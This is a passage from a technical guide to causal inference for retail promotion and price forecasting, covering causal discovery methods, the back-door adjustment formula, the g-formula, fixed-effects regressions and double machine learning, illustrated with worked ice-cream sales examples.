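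The lines that remain undirected are those on which the equivalent graphs disagree, such as the two footfall graphs.

Score-based methods score each graph on how well it fits the data, subtract a penalty for every arrow, and look for the graph with the highest score. Gupta and Surendran note that the number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. The nine variables of the retail graph allow more than a quadrillion, even without the copies for each week. A common shortcut called hill climbing therefore starts from one graph and keeps making the single change that most improves the score, though it may stop at a graph that scores higher than similar graphs but is not the best overall. The usual scores give equivalent graphs the same value. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) describes how to combine such a search with expert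 knowledge, which for a retailer could mean ruling out any arrow that points into season or backwards in time.

Both approaches depend on assumptions that are hard to meet with retail data. PC assumes that every common cause of two recorded variables is also recorded, but the festival is an unrecorded common cause. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh list a related method, FCI, that allows for hidden common causes.

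PC and FCI also assume faithfulness, meaning that no two effects cancel exactly. Planners may cause such a cancellation on purpose. Suppose a store sells 100 tubs in a normal week and 80 in a weak one, and the planner runs a promotion in every weak week, which adds 20 tubs. The store then sells 100 tubs every week, so promotions and sales look unrelated. PC removes the arrow between them, although each promotion sold 20 extra tubs.

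Kolassa points out that daily sales of one product in one store are low counts with many zeros. This is a problem for common independence tests, which assume normally distributed data and have little chance of detecting a real effect when most days show no sales.

Lai and Bessler tested causal discovery on the prices and sales of Coke and Pepsi multipacks in four Dominick's stores, over at most 253 weeks. Their three variables were the retail price, the manufacturer's price and the number of packs sold. For most series, they searched for causal links only in the variation that past weeks did not explain. PC often left the lines undirected. They also used LiNGAM, which can find directions if effects are linear and the unexplained variation is not bell-shaped. LiNGAM typically drew an arrow from the retail price to the manufacturer's price, which they interpret as evidence of the retailer's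 bargaining power.

That arrow points the opposite way from supplier funding → promotion. If suppliers' discounts prompted price cuts in the store, the manufacturer's price should come before the retail price. The result is a reason to ask Dominick's buyers how deals came about, but not a reason to reverse the arrow. LiNGAM, like PC, assumes no hidden common causes, and the search left out season and competitors' prices. Lai and Bessler also calculated the manufacturer's price from the store's profit margin, so an error in the retail price could carry over into it. When they relaxed the rule for discarding weak arrows, more patterns appeared. In a simulation they cite, where LiNGAM's assumptions held, the method recovered about 80% of the orderings of three variables from 250 observations.

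The market-research firm GfK tried a different method on weekly store prices and sales of technology products. Gmeiner (2020), in *Causal discovery with Point of Sales data*, combined the firm's business rules with invariant causal prediction, which looks for causes whose relationship to sales stays the same when circumstances change. He reports better sales predictions in the abstract but gives no figures there.

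### Language models that propose arrows

A language model can draw on written knowledge about stores that the sales records lack. Gupta and Surendran mention the simplest approach, which is to give a model the variable names and ask for the most likely arrows, though they do not test it. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Augur*, built a more elaborate system:

1. It picks the pairs of variables with the strongest correlations.
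2. A large language model reads both series as lists of numbers and decides whether one causes the other, a common cause drives both, or the link is spurious.
3. If the arrows form a cycle, the model removes the least plausible one.
4. A smaller model learns from the resulting graphs and makes the forecasts.

The system's data covered air quality, wind power, traffic and finance, but not retail. It was tested on predicting trends, such as whether wind power would exceed its average, so the results do not show how well the arrows predict the effect of an intervention. For training, Cui and colleagues kept the graphs that agreed most with the model's other attempts at the same data, but a model can repeat the same mistake across attempts. Starting from strong correlations would also miss a planner's habit of scheduling promotions in weak weeks.

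For a retailer, a language model is probably most useful for suggesting arrows that the planner forgot, which someone at the chain then confirms or rejects. It could also read planning documents and emails, where a local festival is more likely to appear than in the sales data.

### Software

Li recommends CausalNex, a Python library that learns graphs from data and lets experts edit them. It is no longer a good choice for new work. According to the notice on McKinsey's *CausalNex* page, the company discontinued it on 24 June 2026 and will not fix security flaws.

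DoWhy estimates effects and tests assumptions, usually starting from a graph that the analyst supplies. In August 2026, the download statistics on pepy.tech's *dowhy* page showed about 200,000 downloads a month and listed version 0.14, from November 2025, as the latest. Version 0.12 added support for time series, which the release notes on SourceForge (2024) still marked as experimental, so a forecaster with an unrolled graph should first try it on simulated sales where the true effect is known.

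## Choosing what to adjust for

After drawing a graph, a forecaster has to decide which variables to hold fixed when comparing promoted with unpromoted weeks. Leaving out season mixes summer demand into the promotion's effect, while holding footfall fixed removes part of that effect. With the back-door criterion, which Judea Pearl published in 1993, the forecaster can choose the variables from the arrows in the graph before looking at the sales figures.

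### The criterion and the formula

For the effect of a promotion on sales, a set of variables Z meets the criterion if:

- Z contains nothing that the promotion affects, directly or through other variables
- Z blocks every back-door path between promotion and sales (one that starts with an arrow into promotion)

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains why the adjustment set has to block every back-door path but leave open the paths that run forward from the promotion to sales. Back-door paths carry association that the promotion did not cause, while the forward paths carry its effect. In the small ice-cream graph, the only back-door path is promotion ← summer → sales, and holding summer fixed blocks it.

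If Z meets the criterion, the adjustment formula gives the interventional forecast from past records:

E[S | do(P = p)] = Σ_z E[S | P = p, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

Here S is sales, P is the promotion, and p is one value of P, such as "promoted". Each z is one combination of values of the adjustment variables, such as "high season, large store".

- E[S | P = p, Z = z] is the average of past sales in store-weeks of kind z that had promotion setting p.
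- P(Z = z) is the share of all store-weeks, promoted or not, that are of kind z.
- Σ_z adds up the results for every kind of store-week.

Replacing P(Z = z) with the share of kind z among promoted weeks alone would give the conditional forecast for a promoted week.

### A hundred store-weeks

Suppose a chain has records of ice-cream sales for 100 store-weeks, half of them in high season, and season is the only confounder.

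| | Promoted store-weeks | Mean sales, promoted | Unpromoted store-weeks | Mean sales, unpromoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High season | 40 | 230 | 10 | 200 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 130 | 40 | 100 |
| All | 50 | 210 | 50 | 120 |

The bottom row is the average of the rows above, weighted by store-weeks. This gives (40 × 230 + 10 × 130) ÷ 50 = 210 for promoted weeks and (10 × 200 + 40 × 100) ÷ 50 = 120 for unpromoted weeks, a raw difference of 90 tubs.

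The adjustment formula weights the two seasons by their shares of all 100 store-weeks, which are one half each:

- with the promotion: 0.5 × 230 + 0.5 × 130 = 180
- without it: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

The adjusted effect is 30 tubs, the same as the difference within each season. High season made up 80% of the promoted weeks but only 20% of the unpromoted ones, and stores sell 100 more tubs a week in high season, so season accounts for the other 0.6 × 100 = 60 tubs of the raw difference.

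If the planner schedules a promotion for an ordinary week and adds the raw difference to the usual 100 tubs, the order will be 190. The store can expect to sell only 130, so about 60 tubs will stay in the freezer. The raw difference can also make an unprofitable promotion look profitable. If each extra tub earns $1 and the promotion costs $50 per store, the planner will predict a gain of $40 per store when the expected result is a loss of $20.

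The adjusted figure of 180 would also be the wrong order for that week, because it is the average the stores would sell if the chain promoted every week of the year. The planner needs the average for that kind of week, which is 130.

The weights also matter when the forecast period differs from the past. If only a fifth of next quarter's store-weeks fall in high season, the forecast with promotions everywhere is 0.2 × 230 + 0.8 × 130 = 150 instead of 180. The uplift stays at 30 only because it is the same in both seasons. If it were 50 in high season and 10 in ordinary weeks, the past average would still be 30, but next quarter's would be 18.

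Forastiere, Li and Baccini (2024), in *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions*, work out what else such a forecast requires, using public health policies as their example. The effect within each kind of week has to stay the same, even when unrecorded conditions change. The forecaster also has to predict the adjustment variables. Next summer's dates are already known, for example, but competitors' prices have to be forecast.

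Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge list two conditions for the formula besides the back-door criterion. The first is consistency, which means that "promoted" must refer to the same action in the records and in the plan. If past promotions combined a price cut with a display, the adjusted effect of 30 does not apply to a price cut alone. The second is overlap, which requires both promoted and unpromoted cases for each kind of week. The 100 store-weeks meet this condition, but only ten high-season weeks had no promotion. If one of those ten had sold 100 fewer tubs, the adjusted effect would rise from 30 to 35.

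### What the retail graph requires

Adjusting for every direct cause of the promotion always meets the back-door criterion, because the first step of every back-door path is from the promotion to one of these causes. In the retail graph, these causes are store size, season, supplier funding, competitors' prices, leftover stock, last week's sales and the local festival.

The forecaster can drop supplier funding from this list. Season is its only cause, and it affects sales only through the promotion, so adjusting for season blocks every confounding path through funding. Adjusting for funding as well can increase bias. Among weeks with the same funding, more of the remaining differences in promotion come from the unrecorded festival, so the festival distorts the comparison more. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification and show that, in linear models, adjusting for such a variable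 divides the bias from a hidden confounder by 1 − r², where r² is the share of the variation in promotions that the variable explains. If funding explains half of that variation, adjusting for it doubles the bias.

Location, by contrast, is not needed to block any path once the direct causes are held fixed, but it still affects sales. Adjusting for it removes differences between good and bad sites, which makes the estimate more precise. When the forecaster has a choice, Cinelli and colleagues advise adjusting for variables close to the outcome rather than variables close to the cause. They also list free programs, such as dagitty, that find the valid adjustment sets for any graph.

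The festival is harder to deal with, because no other recorded variable blocks the path promotion ← festival → sales. The error depends on how much a festival adds to sales and how much more often festivals fall in promoted weeks. If a festival adds 50 tubs and takes place in 20% of promoted weeks but in no unpromoted ones, the estimated uplift is 50 × 0.2 = 10 tubs too high. Wang and Huang (2022) regard this situation as normal in *Scalable Nonparametric Price Elasticity Estimation*. They write that prices often respond to demand shocks the analyst can't observe, such as unmeasured promotional activity or new packaging, except in rare cases with experimental price changes.

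Sometimes a related variable can block the path even if nobody recorded the festival. If the planner wrote down a sales forecast before choosing the promotion, and the festival influenced the choice only through that forecast, the path is promotion ← planner's forecast ← festival → sales, and holding the forecast fixed blocks it. If the festival raises ice-cream sales only by bringing visitors to town, the path is promotion ← festival → visitors → sales. Holding fixed the council's count of cars in the town's car parks may then come close to blocking the path between the festival and sales.

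The car count shows that one rule in Li's review is too strict. Li writes that an adjustment set must contain ancestors of the causal variable, meaning variables from which a chain of arrows leads to it. The number of visitors is not an ancestor of the promotion, because the planner reacts to the festival and not to the visitors. It is still a valid adjustment variable, but a forecaster who followed Li's rule would discard it. *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams* (2012) proves the correct rule, which is that a minimal adjustment set (one from which nothing can be removed) contains only ancestors of the cause or of the outcome, and nothing that the cause affects.

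### Variables to leave out

Footfall helps to explain sales, but adjusting for it removes the part of a promotion's effect that comes from attracting more visitors. Suppose that in an ordinary week 1,000 people visit an unpromoted store and buy 100 tubs, while 1,200 people visit a promoted store and buy 130. At the unpromoted rate, 1,200 visitors would buy 120 tubs. Comparing stores with equal footfall therefore gives an uplift of 10 tubs and misses the 20 that come from the extra visitors. Adjusting for something that footfall causes, such as the number of till receipts, also removes part of the effect.

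Even the 10 may be a wrong estimate of how the promotion affects people already in the store. Sunshine brings people in and also makes them buy more ice cream, so footfall is a collider on the path promotion → footfall ← sunshine → sales. If two stores each had 1,200 visitors and only one ran a promotion, the other probably had better weather, so comparing their sales mixes the effect of the weather with that of the promotion.

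Li's other mistake, the supposed back-door path from store size through promotions to sales, also involves a mediator. If large stores run more promotions because they have the space, those promotions are part of the effect of store size. Adjusting for them would change the question to how much more a large store sells than a small one that promotes equally often. Li's own rule excludes variables on the path from cause to outcome, so it excludes promotions here. If location influences both store size and promotions, it creates a real back-door path, and adjusting for location blocks that path without removing any of the effect of store size.

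Dropping records can have the same effect as adjusting for a variable. Suppose that in five of the ten promoted ordinary weeks the store sold 110 tubs, and in the other five it sold 150 and emptied the freezer. The freezer never emptied in an unpromoted week. A forecaster who discards the weeks with empty freezers compares 110 with 100 and finds an uplift of 10 instead of 30. It is safer to keep those weeks and estimate how many more tubs the store would have sold with enough stock.

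Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for everything that was fixed before the promotion, as some textbooks advise, can also bias the estimate. Suppose a chain keeps detailed records only for a panel of stores, each chosen either because an ice-cream maker took an interest in it or because local demand was strong. The maker's interest also brings promotions, and strong demand also raises sales. Panel membership is fixed before any promotion, but it is a collider, and analysing only the panel adjusts for it. Within the panel, stores that the maker ignored must have strong demand, so unpromoted stores tend to have stronger demand than promoted ones and the estimated uplift is too low.

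The opposite rule, never to adjust for anything the promotion affects, is stricter than necessary but safe. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, give a broader criterion that identifies every valid adjustment set, including some with variables that the cause affects. They also prove that removing those variables from a valid set leaves a set that meets the back-door criterion, so a forecaster who leaves them out can still estimate any effect that adjustment could estimate.

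### Last week's sales

Last week's sales belong in the adjustment set for a one-week promotion because a buyer may have chosen the promotion in response to them, and this week's promotion cannot change them.

A plan that covers several weeks is different, because last week's promotion affects this week's sales partly through last week's sales. Suppose that, in ordinary weeks, 80% of stores with a promotion in week 1 have strong sales that week, against 30% of stores without one. Strong sales in week 1 leave a store short of stock, so a store without a promotion in week 2 sells 80 tubs that week if week 1 was strong and 100 if it was weak. Buyers also tend to promote in week 2 after a weak week 1.

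If the forecaster holds week 1 sales fixed, the week 1 promotion seems to have no effect on week 2, because stores with the same week 1 sales sell the same amount in week 2. If the forecaster leaves week 1 sales out, the estimated effect of the week 2 promotion includes the effect of the fuller freezers that follow a weak week. Google's *Causal graph*, part of the documentation for its software that estimates how marketing affects sales, notes that a single regression cannot recover the joint effect in this situation.

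The University of Oxford's *Time-varying confounding*, a chapter of course notes, describes the same problem and points to the solution that James Robins proposed in 1986, the g-formula. For two weeks, with L standing for strong or weak sales in week 1, it is:

E[S₂ | do(P₁ = p₁, P₂ = p₂)] = Σ_l E[S₂ | P₁ = p₁, P₂ = p₂, L = l] × P(L = l | P₁ = p₁)

The weights are the shares of strong and weak first weeks among stores with the chosen week 1 promotion status, because promoting in week 1 changes those shares. With a promotion in week 1 only, expected sales in week 2 are 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 100 = 84. With no promotion in either week, they are 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94. The week 1 promotion therefore reduces expected sales in week 2 by 10 tubs. This assumes that, among ordinary weeks, nothing else confounds either promotion.

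Many forecasting models take last week's sales as an input, which exposes them to this error. *How to Make Causal Inferences with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data*, written for political scientists, shows that a standard regression on past outcomes and on current and past causes can give biased estimates of delayed effects. The error is easy to make with a two-week promotion. In the second week, last week's sales already include the uplift, so the model's estimate for last week's sales picks up part of the promotion's effect. If the buyer fixed both weeks in advance, the forecaster can avoid this by using sales from the last week before the promotion instead.

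### An effect that changed sign

Gupta and Surendran chose controls without a causal graph in a study of sales at Lowe's, published in December 2025. Their data on product lines from 2019 to 2024 had 64 columns. To simplify the problem, they repeatedly deleted columns that had a correlation above 0.3 with another column, until seven remained: seasonality, underperforming products, inventory, out-of-stock items, negative customer perception, unresponsive sellers and stock market trends.

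A filter like this tends to delete confounders, because a confounder correlates with the cause it influences. In the 100 store-weeks, the correlation between high season and promotion is 0.6. The filter would delete one of the two columns, and if it deleted season, the estimated uplift would go back to 90.

Gupta and Surendran then used double machine learning to estimate how unresponsive sellers affect sales. When they controlled only for negative customer perception, sales rose with unresponsiveness. When they also controlled for underperforming products and out-of-stock items, the slope became negative. They had expected a negative effect and concluded that controlling for more confounders had given "the correct sign".

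Their conclusion depends on the three controls being confounders, but they may not be. If a seller does not answer, customers may complain and products may run out, which would make customer perception and out-of-stock items mediators. A product may also count as underperforming because it sells badly, and adjusting for an effect of sales biases the estimate. The study includes no graph that would rule out these possibilities.

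Wrong sets of controls often produce an estimate with the expected sign, so the sign does not show whether the controls are right. We expect a promotion to raise ice-cream sales, and the raw difference of 90 and the uplift of 10 from comparing stores with equal footfall are both positive, but the true uplift is 30.

A forecaster who adds controls until the estimate has the expected sign, and then stops, is selecting the model to match the expectation, so the data cannot contradict it. A change of sign also doesn't show that the estimate is closer to the truth. Cinelli and colleagues give a case where a control blocks one back-door path and opens another, and the graph alone cannot show whether adding it increases or reduces the bias. An unexpected sign is a good reason to recheck the graph, but the forecaster should justify each control by its place in the graph, ideally before seeing any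 estimates.

### When the two forecasts coincide

Once Z meets the back-door criterion, promoted and unpromoted weeks of the same kind differ only through the promotion and by chance. Setting the promotion then gives the same expected sales as observing it:

E[S | do(P = p), Z = z] = E[S | P = p, Z = z]

An ordinary forecasting model estimates the right-hand side when its inputs are the promotion and Z. If Z is a valid adjustment set and there is overlap, the model's conditional forecast is therefore also the interventional forecast. For example, a model fitted to the 100 store-weeks with season as an input forecasts 130 tubs for an ordinary week with a promotion, whether the planner observes the promotion or decides to run it.

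Marín, Ardanza-Trevijano and Sabio (2025), in *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms*, use this result to set prices at the Spanish bank BBVA. A client asks several dealers for a price on a bond, and the bank wants to know how likely it is to win the trade at each price it could quote. They check each path in the graph and find that it is enough to adjust for market volatility and the features of the request, the bond and the client. An ordinary prediction model with those inputs can then estimate the effect of a price. They leave out the bank's revenue, which is a collider because both the price and the outcome of the trade affect it. A dealer who sets prices from only some of the features still has to fit the model with all of them, then average over the rest. Similarly, a retailer that runs one promotion across the whole chain can fit the model with store features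 and average its predictions over the stores.

That average is easy to compute from any fitted model. The forecaster sets the promotion to "yes" in every past store-week, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the forecasts, then repeats this with "no". For the 100 store-weeks, the averages are 180 and 150. Data scientists call this calculation a partial dependence plot, and Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that its formula is the same as the adjustment formula. The plot shows a causal effect only if the model's other inputs meet the back-door criterion. If those inputs include footfall, the plot shows the uplift at equal footfall.

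The inputs that best predict sales may therefore be the wrong ones for answering a what-if question. In *control variables*, another page of the same documentation, Google states that its model is meant to infer the effects of media, not to predict accurately, and that users should choose controls for that purpose. A retailer may need one model for ordering stock, which uses every useful input, and another for planning promotions, which uses a valid adjustment set.

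A model will also return a forecast, without any warning, when overlap is missing. Suppose the chain had promoted ice cream in all 50 high-season store-weeks, and we used a decision tree to forecast high-season sales without a promotion, where the true figure is 200. If the tree split the records by season first, it would forecast 230, the average of the promoted high-season weeks. If it split them by promotion first, it would forecast 100, the average of the unpromoted ordinary weeks.

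## Estimating the effect of a price cut or promotion

Four averages were enough to estimate the effect from the 100 store-weeks of ice-cream sales, because season was the only confounder and had two values. A real adjustment set may include leftover stock, competitors' prices and last week's sales, and price cuts can be any size. Hardly any two store-weeks match on all of these, so the forecaster needs a model to compare weeks that are only similar.

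### Regression with product and week effects

Many retail analysts start with a log-log regression, which relates the logarithm of units sold, q, to the logarithm of price, p:

log q = a + β log p + other terms

The coefficient β is the price elasticity. A 20% price cut multiplies sales by 0.8 to the power β. *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (2026) uses these regressions as its main benchmark because they are quick to fit and easy to interpret. If the regression also includes a second product's price, the coefficient on that price is the cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in the first product's sales when the second product's price rises by 1%.

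A planner can't use a category's elasticity for one brand. The same paper cites a review of 191 estimates of beer's price elasticity, which average −0.20 after corrections for publication bias and other problems. Drinkers switch brands more readily than they give up beer, so one brand's sales usually respond much more strongly to its own price.

Zero has no logarithm, which is a problem for products that often sell nothing. Dropping the zeros distorts the result. Suppose a slow product sells two units in half of its full-price weeks and none in the other half, but two units in every discounted week. The discount doubles average sales from one unit to two, but without the zero weeks the average is two either way. Poisson regression avoids this by taking the logarithm of expected sales, which are above zero even if some weeks are not:

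log E[q] = e log(1 − d) + u_i + c_t

Here e is the elasticity and d is the discount as a share of the regular price. The fixed effects u_i and c_t are constants that the regression estimates along with e, one for each product i (or each product in each store) and one for each week t. Despite the method's name, sales need not follow a Poisson distribution. The formula for expected sales does have to be right, and the margin of error has to account for correlation in a product's sales from week to week.

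The product effect u_i accounts for everything about a product and its store that stays the same, such as the popularity of a flavour, the size of the store and its location. The estimate of e therefore comes from comparing a product's discounted weeks with its own full-price weeks. The week effect c_t accounts for anything that raises or lowers all sales by the same percentage in a given week, such as a public holiday.

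Product and week fixed effects do not remove a confounder that affects only some products in some weeks. If the data include both ice cream and soup, a single effect for a week in July is too low for ice cream and too high for soup, so ice cream's summer peak still inflates the estimate. Separate week effects for each category solve this, but if the chain discounts ice cream in every store at once, they also absorb the effect of the discount, because no store sells ice cream at full price that week for comparison. A festival in one town remains a confounder with either kind of week effect.

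Product effects also cause an error when buyers respond to weak sales with promotions. Suppose a store normally sells 100 tubs a week, sells 80 in one week by chance, and then runs a promotion that adds 30 tubs to the normal 100. With data from only these two weeks, the regression compares 130 with 80 and estimates an uplift of 50 instead of 30. With a year of data, the bad week is one of 51 unpromoted weeks, and the error falls from 20 tubs to less than one.

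The form of the model also affects the forecast. A Poisson regression on the 100 store-weeks, with an effect for each season and one for promotion, estimates that a promotion multiplies sales by 1.20. The raw ratio is 210 ÷ 120 = 1.75, so the regression removes most of the confounding. But promotions in that table add 30 tubs in both seasons, which is 15% in high season and 30% in ordinary weeks, and the regression fits a single percentage to both. It therefore forecasts 123 tubs for a promoted ordinary week instead of 130. Adding a separate promotion effect for each season would fix the forecast.

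### Comparing each product with itself

In a linear model, including product effects is the same as subtracting each product's average from its sales and from its discount. *A Debiased Machine Learning Framework for Optimizing Price Promotion within E-commerce* (Zhang, Nurbavliyev and colleagues, 2025) applied this subtraction, which it called the Delta Method, before fitting more flexible models. The data covered two months of daily sales for more than half a million products at an online furniture retailer, which offered discounts of 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

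The table shows average daily units per product at each discount, followed by what three fitted models predict if the retailer gave every product that discount.

| Discount | Average in the data | LightGBM | LightGBM with the Delta Method | Neural network with the Delta Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.084 | 0.266 | 0.224 | 0.099 |
| 5% | 0.543 | 0.372 | 0.230 | 0.180 |
| 10% | 0.418 | 0.299 | 0.246 | 0.260 |
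| 15% | 0.448 | 0.313 | 0.286 | 0.330 |
| 20% | 0.308 | 0.202 | 0.320 | 0.393 |
| 25% | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.346 | 0.451 |

In the raw data, products at 5% off sold best. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retailer tended to give its popular products that discount. Ordinary LightGBM reproduced the pattern, so a planner using it would conclude that a 25% discount sells less than no discount. After the subtraction, predicted sales rose with each increase in the discount. The share of variation in the test data that LightGBM explained also rose, from 62% to 70%.

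Both Delta models correctly predict that discounts raise sales, but their estimates differ in size. A 25% discount multiplies predicted sales by 1.5 in LightGBM and by 4.6 in the neural network, which correspond to elasticities of about −1.5 and −5.3. Zhang and colleagues judged causal validity by whether sales rose with the discount, and both models pass that test, so it cannot show which estimate is more accurate. The subtraction also does not remove the effects of anything else that changed during the two months, such as a decline in a product's sales that led the retailer to discount it.

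The retailer then ran a two-week live test on about 3 million products. It randomly split them between its existing system and a new one that used LightGBM with the Delta Method, and kept the discount budget and the optimisation step the same. Products under the new system brought in 3% more revenue and 2% more profit. The existing system used XGBoost, so the test changed both the model and the method, and the gain can't be credited to the Delta Method alone. The comparison would also overstate the gain if discounted sofas in one group took sales from sofas in the other.

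### When price is one input among many

Fixed effects handle what is constant, but the forecaster still has to adjust for confounders that vary, perhaps dozens of them. Models built for prediction can handle many inputs because they hold back. Ridge regression, for instance, minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Fitting it to the 100 store-weeks, with promotion and season as inputs, gives these estimates:

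| Penalty λ | Effect of promotion (tubs) | Effect of high season (tubs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 34.5 | 69.5 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 21.8 |

The penalty causes two errors. It shrinks the promotion's coefficient towards zero, and this error is larger at λ = 100. It also shrinks the season's coefficient, and because most promotions fall in high season, the promotion's coefficient picks up part of the missing season effect. This second error is larger at λ = 10, so the estimate is too high.

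Tree models can miss the effect entirely. A tree limited to one split of the 100 store-weeks will choose the split that best predicts sales. Average sales differ by 118 tubs between the two seasons (224 against 106) and by 90 between the two promotion groups, so the tree splits by season. It then forecasts the same sales with or without a promotion. A second round of splits would recover the 30-tub uplift. In LightGBM, each new tree corrects only part of the remaining error, and forecasters usually stop adding trees when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. Rare promotions hardly affect that accuracy, so training can stop before the trees have captured the whole uplift. The trees may also split on inputs that move with price, such as a display flag or last week's price, instead of on price itself.

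Unrecorded demand often has the opposite effect and inflates the estimated uplift, as it did for LightGBM in Iyer's simulated stores. The total error can therefore be positive or negative.

### Double machine learning by hand

Double machine learning (DML) uses flexible models for prediction only and estimates the effect in a separate, simple step. It starts from two equations:

q = d·θ + g(z) + u

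d = m(z) + v

From here on, d is 1 in a promoted store-week and 0 otherwise, though it could also be the depth of a discount. The adjustment set is z, and θ is the uplift. The function g(z) gives expected sales without the promotion, m(z) is the probability of a promotion in that kind of week, and u and v are what z does not explain. Averaging the first equation over all weeks of the same kind gives their expected sales, l(z) = m(z)·θ + g(z). Subtracting this from the first equation leaves

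q − l(z) = θ·(d − m(z)) + u

The estimated uplift is the slope from regressing leftover sales on leftover promotion, where "leftover" means the actual value minus the model's prediction. Neither prediction model uses the promotion as an input, so neither can shrink the promotion's estimated effect.

In the 100 store-weeks, z is the season. The chain promoted in 80% of high-season weeks and 20% of ordinary ones, and average sales were 224 and 106. These four averages are the predictions, and subtracting them gives the leftovers, or residuals:

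| Store-weeks | Number | Promotion residual | Sales residual | Number × product of residuals | Number × squared promotion residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High season, promoted | 40 | 0.2 | 6 | 48 | 1.6 |
| High season, unpromoted | 10 | −0.8 | −24 | 192 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary, promoted | 10 | 0.8 | 24 | 192 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary, unpromoted | 40 | −0.2 | −6 | 48 | 1.6 |
| Total | 100 | | | 480 | 16 |

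The slope is 480 ÷ 16 = 30 tubs, the same as the adjustment formula gave. The 20 store-weeks that did not follow the chain's usual pattern contribute 80% of both the numerator and the denominator. If sales within each row vary with a standard deviation of 20 tubs, the standard error of the uplift is 20 ÷ √16 = 5 tubs, and a 95% interval is about 20 to 40 tubs. If the chain had promoted half of the store-weeks at random, the denominator would have been 25 and the standard error 4 tubs.

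In this example, the promotion prediction matters more than the sales prediction. If a poor sales model predicts the overall average of 165 for every store-week, while the promotion predictions stay at 80% and 20%, the slope is still 30. If the sales model is right but the promotion model predicts 50% every week, the slope is 480 ÷ 25 = 19. If both models are poor, the slope is 90, the raw difference. A forecaster who has spent years improving sales predictions may therefore improve the estimate more by spending a week on predicting when the buyers promote than by refining the sales model further.

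DML with a single θ can also give a misleading average because it puts most weight on weeks when the promotion was hard to predict. Suppose the chain had run the promotion in 48 of the 50 high-season weeks, and the uplift was 50 tubs in high season and 10 in ordinary weeks. The average uplift over all 100 weeks is 30 tubs, but DML would return about 18. Estimating a separate θ for each season avoids this.

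### Cross-fitting

A flexible enough model can memorise the records it learns from. If it reproduces the sales of every store-week exactly, all the sales residuals are zero, and so is the estimated uplift. Cross-fitting prevents this by never predicting a record with a model that has seen it:

1. Split the records into groups, for example five.
2. For each group, fit the sales model and the promotion model on the other four, and use them to predict this one.
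3. Subtract the predictions to get the residuals.
4. Pool the residuals from all five groups and fit one slope.

The split has to keep related records together. In *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) estimated price effects for clothing and shoes on Amazon. They put all weeks of a product in the same group so that a model could not recognise a product from its other weeks. Because the models never saw the products they had to predict, they could not give each product its own fixed effect. They instead used week-to-week changes in price and sales, which, like fixed effects, remove whatever is constant about a product.

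*Pricing Engine* (Goldman and Quistorff, 2018) presents a Microsoft software package that fits the prediction models and estimates the effects. The package makes a separate forecast for each lead time, using only what was known on the day of the forecast. It therefore never adjusts for footfall during a promotion, which is one of the errors in choosing an adjustment set. If a retailer tends to cut prices and buy advertising in the same weeks, the package computes residuals for each and estimates both effects together, so that the effect of the advertising is not attributed to price.

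Shrinkage can return in the last step if analysts estimate many effects at once, such as one for each region, and use ridge regression to keep the estimates stable. In the ice-cream example, a penalty of 4 on the final slope gives 480 ÷ (16 + 4) = 24 tubs. The package's modified ridge regression penalises only the regions' differences from the average effect. Like the adjustment formula, DML gives a biased estimate if a confounder is not recorded, as Goldman and Quistorff acknowledge.

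### Toy cars and marketing emails

The choice of controls can matter much more than the flexibility of the model. *Adventures in Demand Analysis Using AI* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) studies 9,613 toy cars on Amazon from April to December 2023. Amazon publishes sales ranks instead of units sold, so the paper uses rank as a stand-in for sales and doubles the resulting price effects to approximate elasticities of demand. With controls for the products' characteristics, including numerical summaries of their photos and descriptions, the price effect was between 0 and −0.2, which would mean that buyers barely respond to price. Adding the previous period's price and sales as controls moved it to about −0.5, an elasticity of about −1. After that, using boosted trees instead of linear regression made little difference, and neither did including the photos and descriptions.

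The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) also uses toy cars as an example. Its estimates became more negative as the methods became more flexible, reaching −0.174 when neural networks processed the product descriptions. The textbook interprets this as a sign of better control for confounding. The change was small compared with the one Bach and colleagues got from using past sales and prices, probably because past sales, unlike descriptions, also reflect how prominently Amazon shows a product.

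Photos and descriptions were more useful for identifying which products respond to price. When Bach and colleagues let the price effect vary across products, it ranged from almost 0 to −1.4, and expensive and popular toys responded more. They argue that hidden demand shocks probably have little influence on prices because sellers rarely change prices. But a seller who changes a price three times a year may well time those changes according to demand.

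Hidden confounders are less of a worry when a company chooses promotions by a recorded rule. Ellickson, Kar and Reeder (2023), in *Estimating Marketing Component Effects*, analysed 34 promotional emails that an online clothing retailer sent to more than 1.3 million customers in 2015. They had all 15 customer variables the retailer used to decide who got which email, but not the rule itself, so they approximated it with machine learning.

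Two of the emails offered 20% and 30% off clearance items. The 20% email appeared to do better: 14.5% of recipients opened it and 0.21% bought something, compared with 7.9% and 0.06% for the 30% email. But the retailer had sent the 20% email to its most active customers, whose last purchase was 125 days earlier on average, compared with 963 days for the others. After adjustment for differences between the customers, the 30% email did better on opens, purchases and spending. The method combined predicted outcomes with the probability of receiving each email, which allowed the effect to vary between customers. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because the estimated effect on purchases, 0.91%, is hard to reconcile with such low purchase rates.

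### Checking for overlap

The promotion probabilities predicted by DML show where overlap is missing. In the 100 store-weeks they are 0.8 and 0.2, which is acceptable. If the probability for some kind of week is close to 0 or 1, the data contain almost no similar weeks with the opposite promotion status, and the forecaster can leave those weeks out and limit the conclusion to the rest. For prices, the forecaster can check whether any variation is left after predicting them. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues kept only the 186,335 of 626,919 weekly records in which a price had changed.

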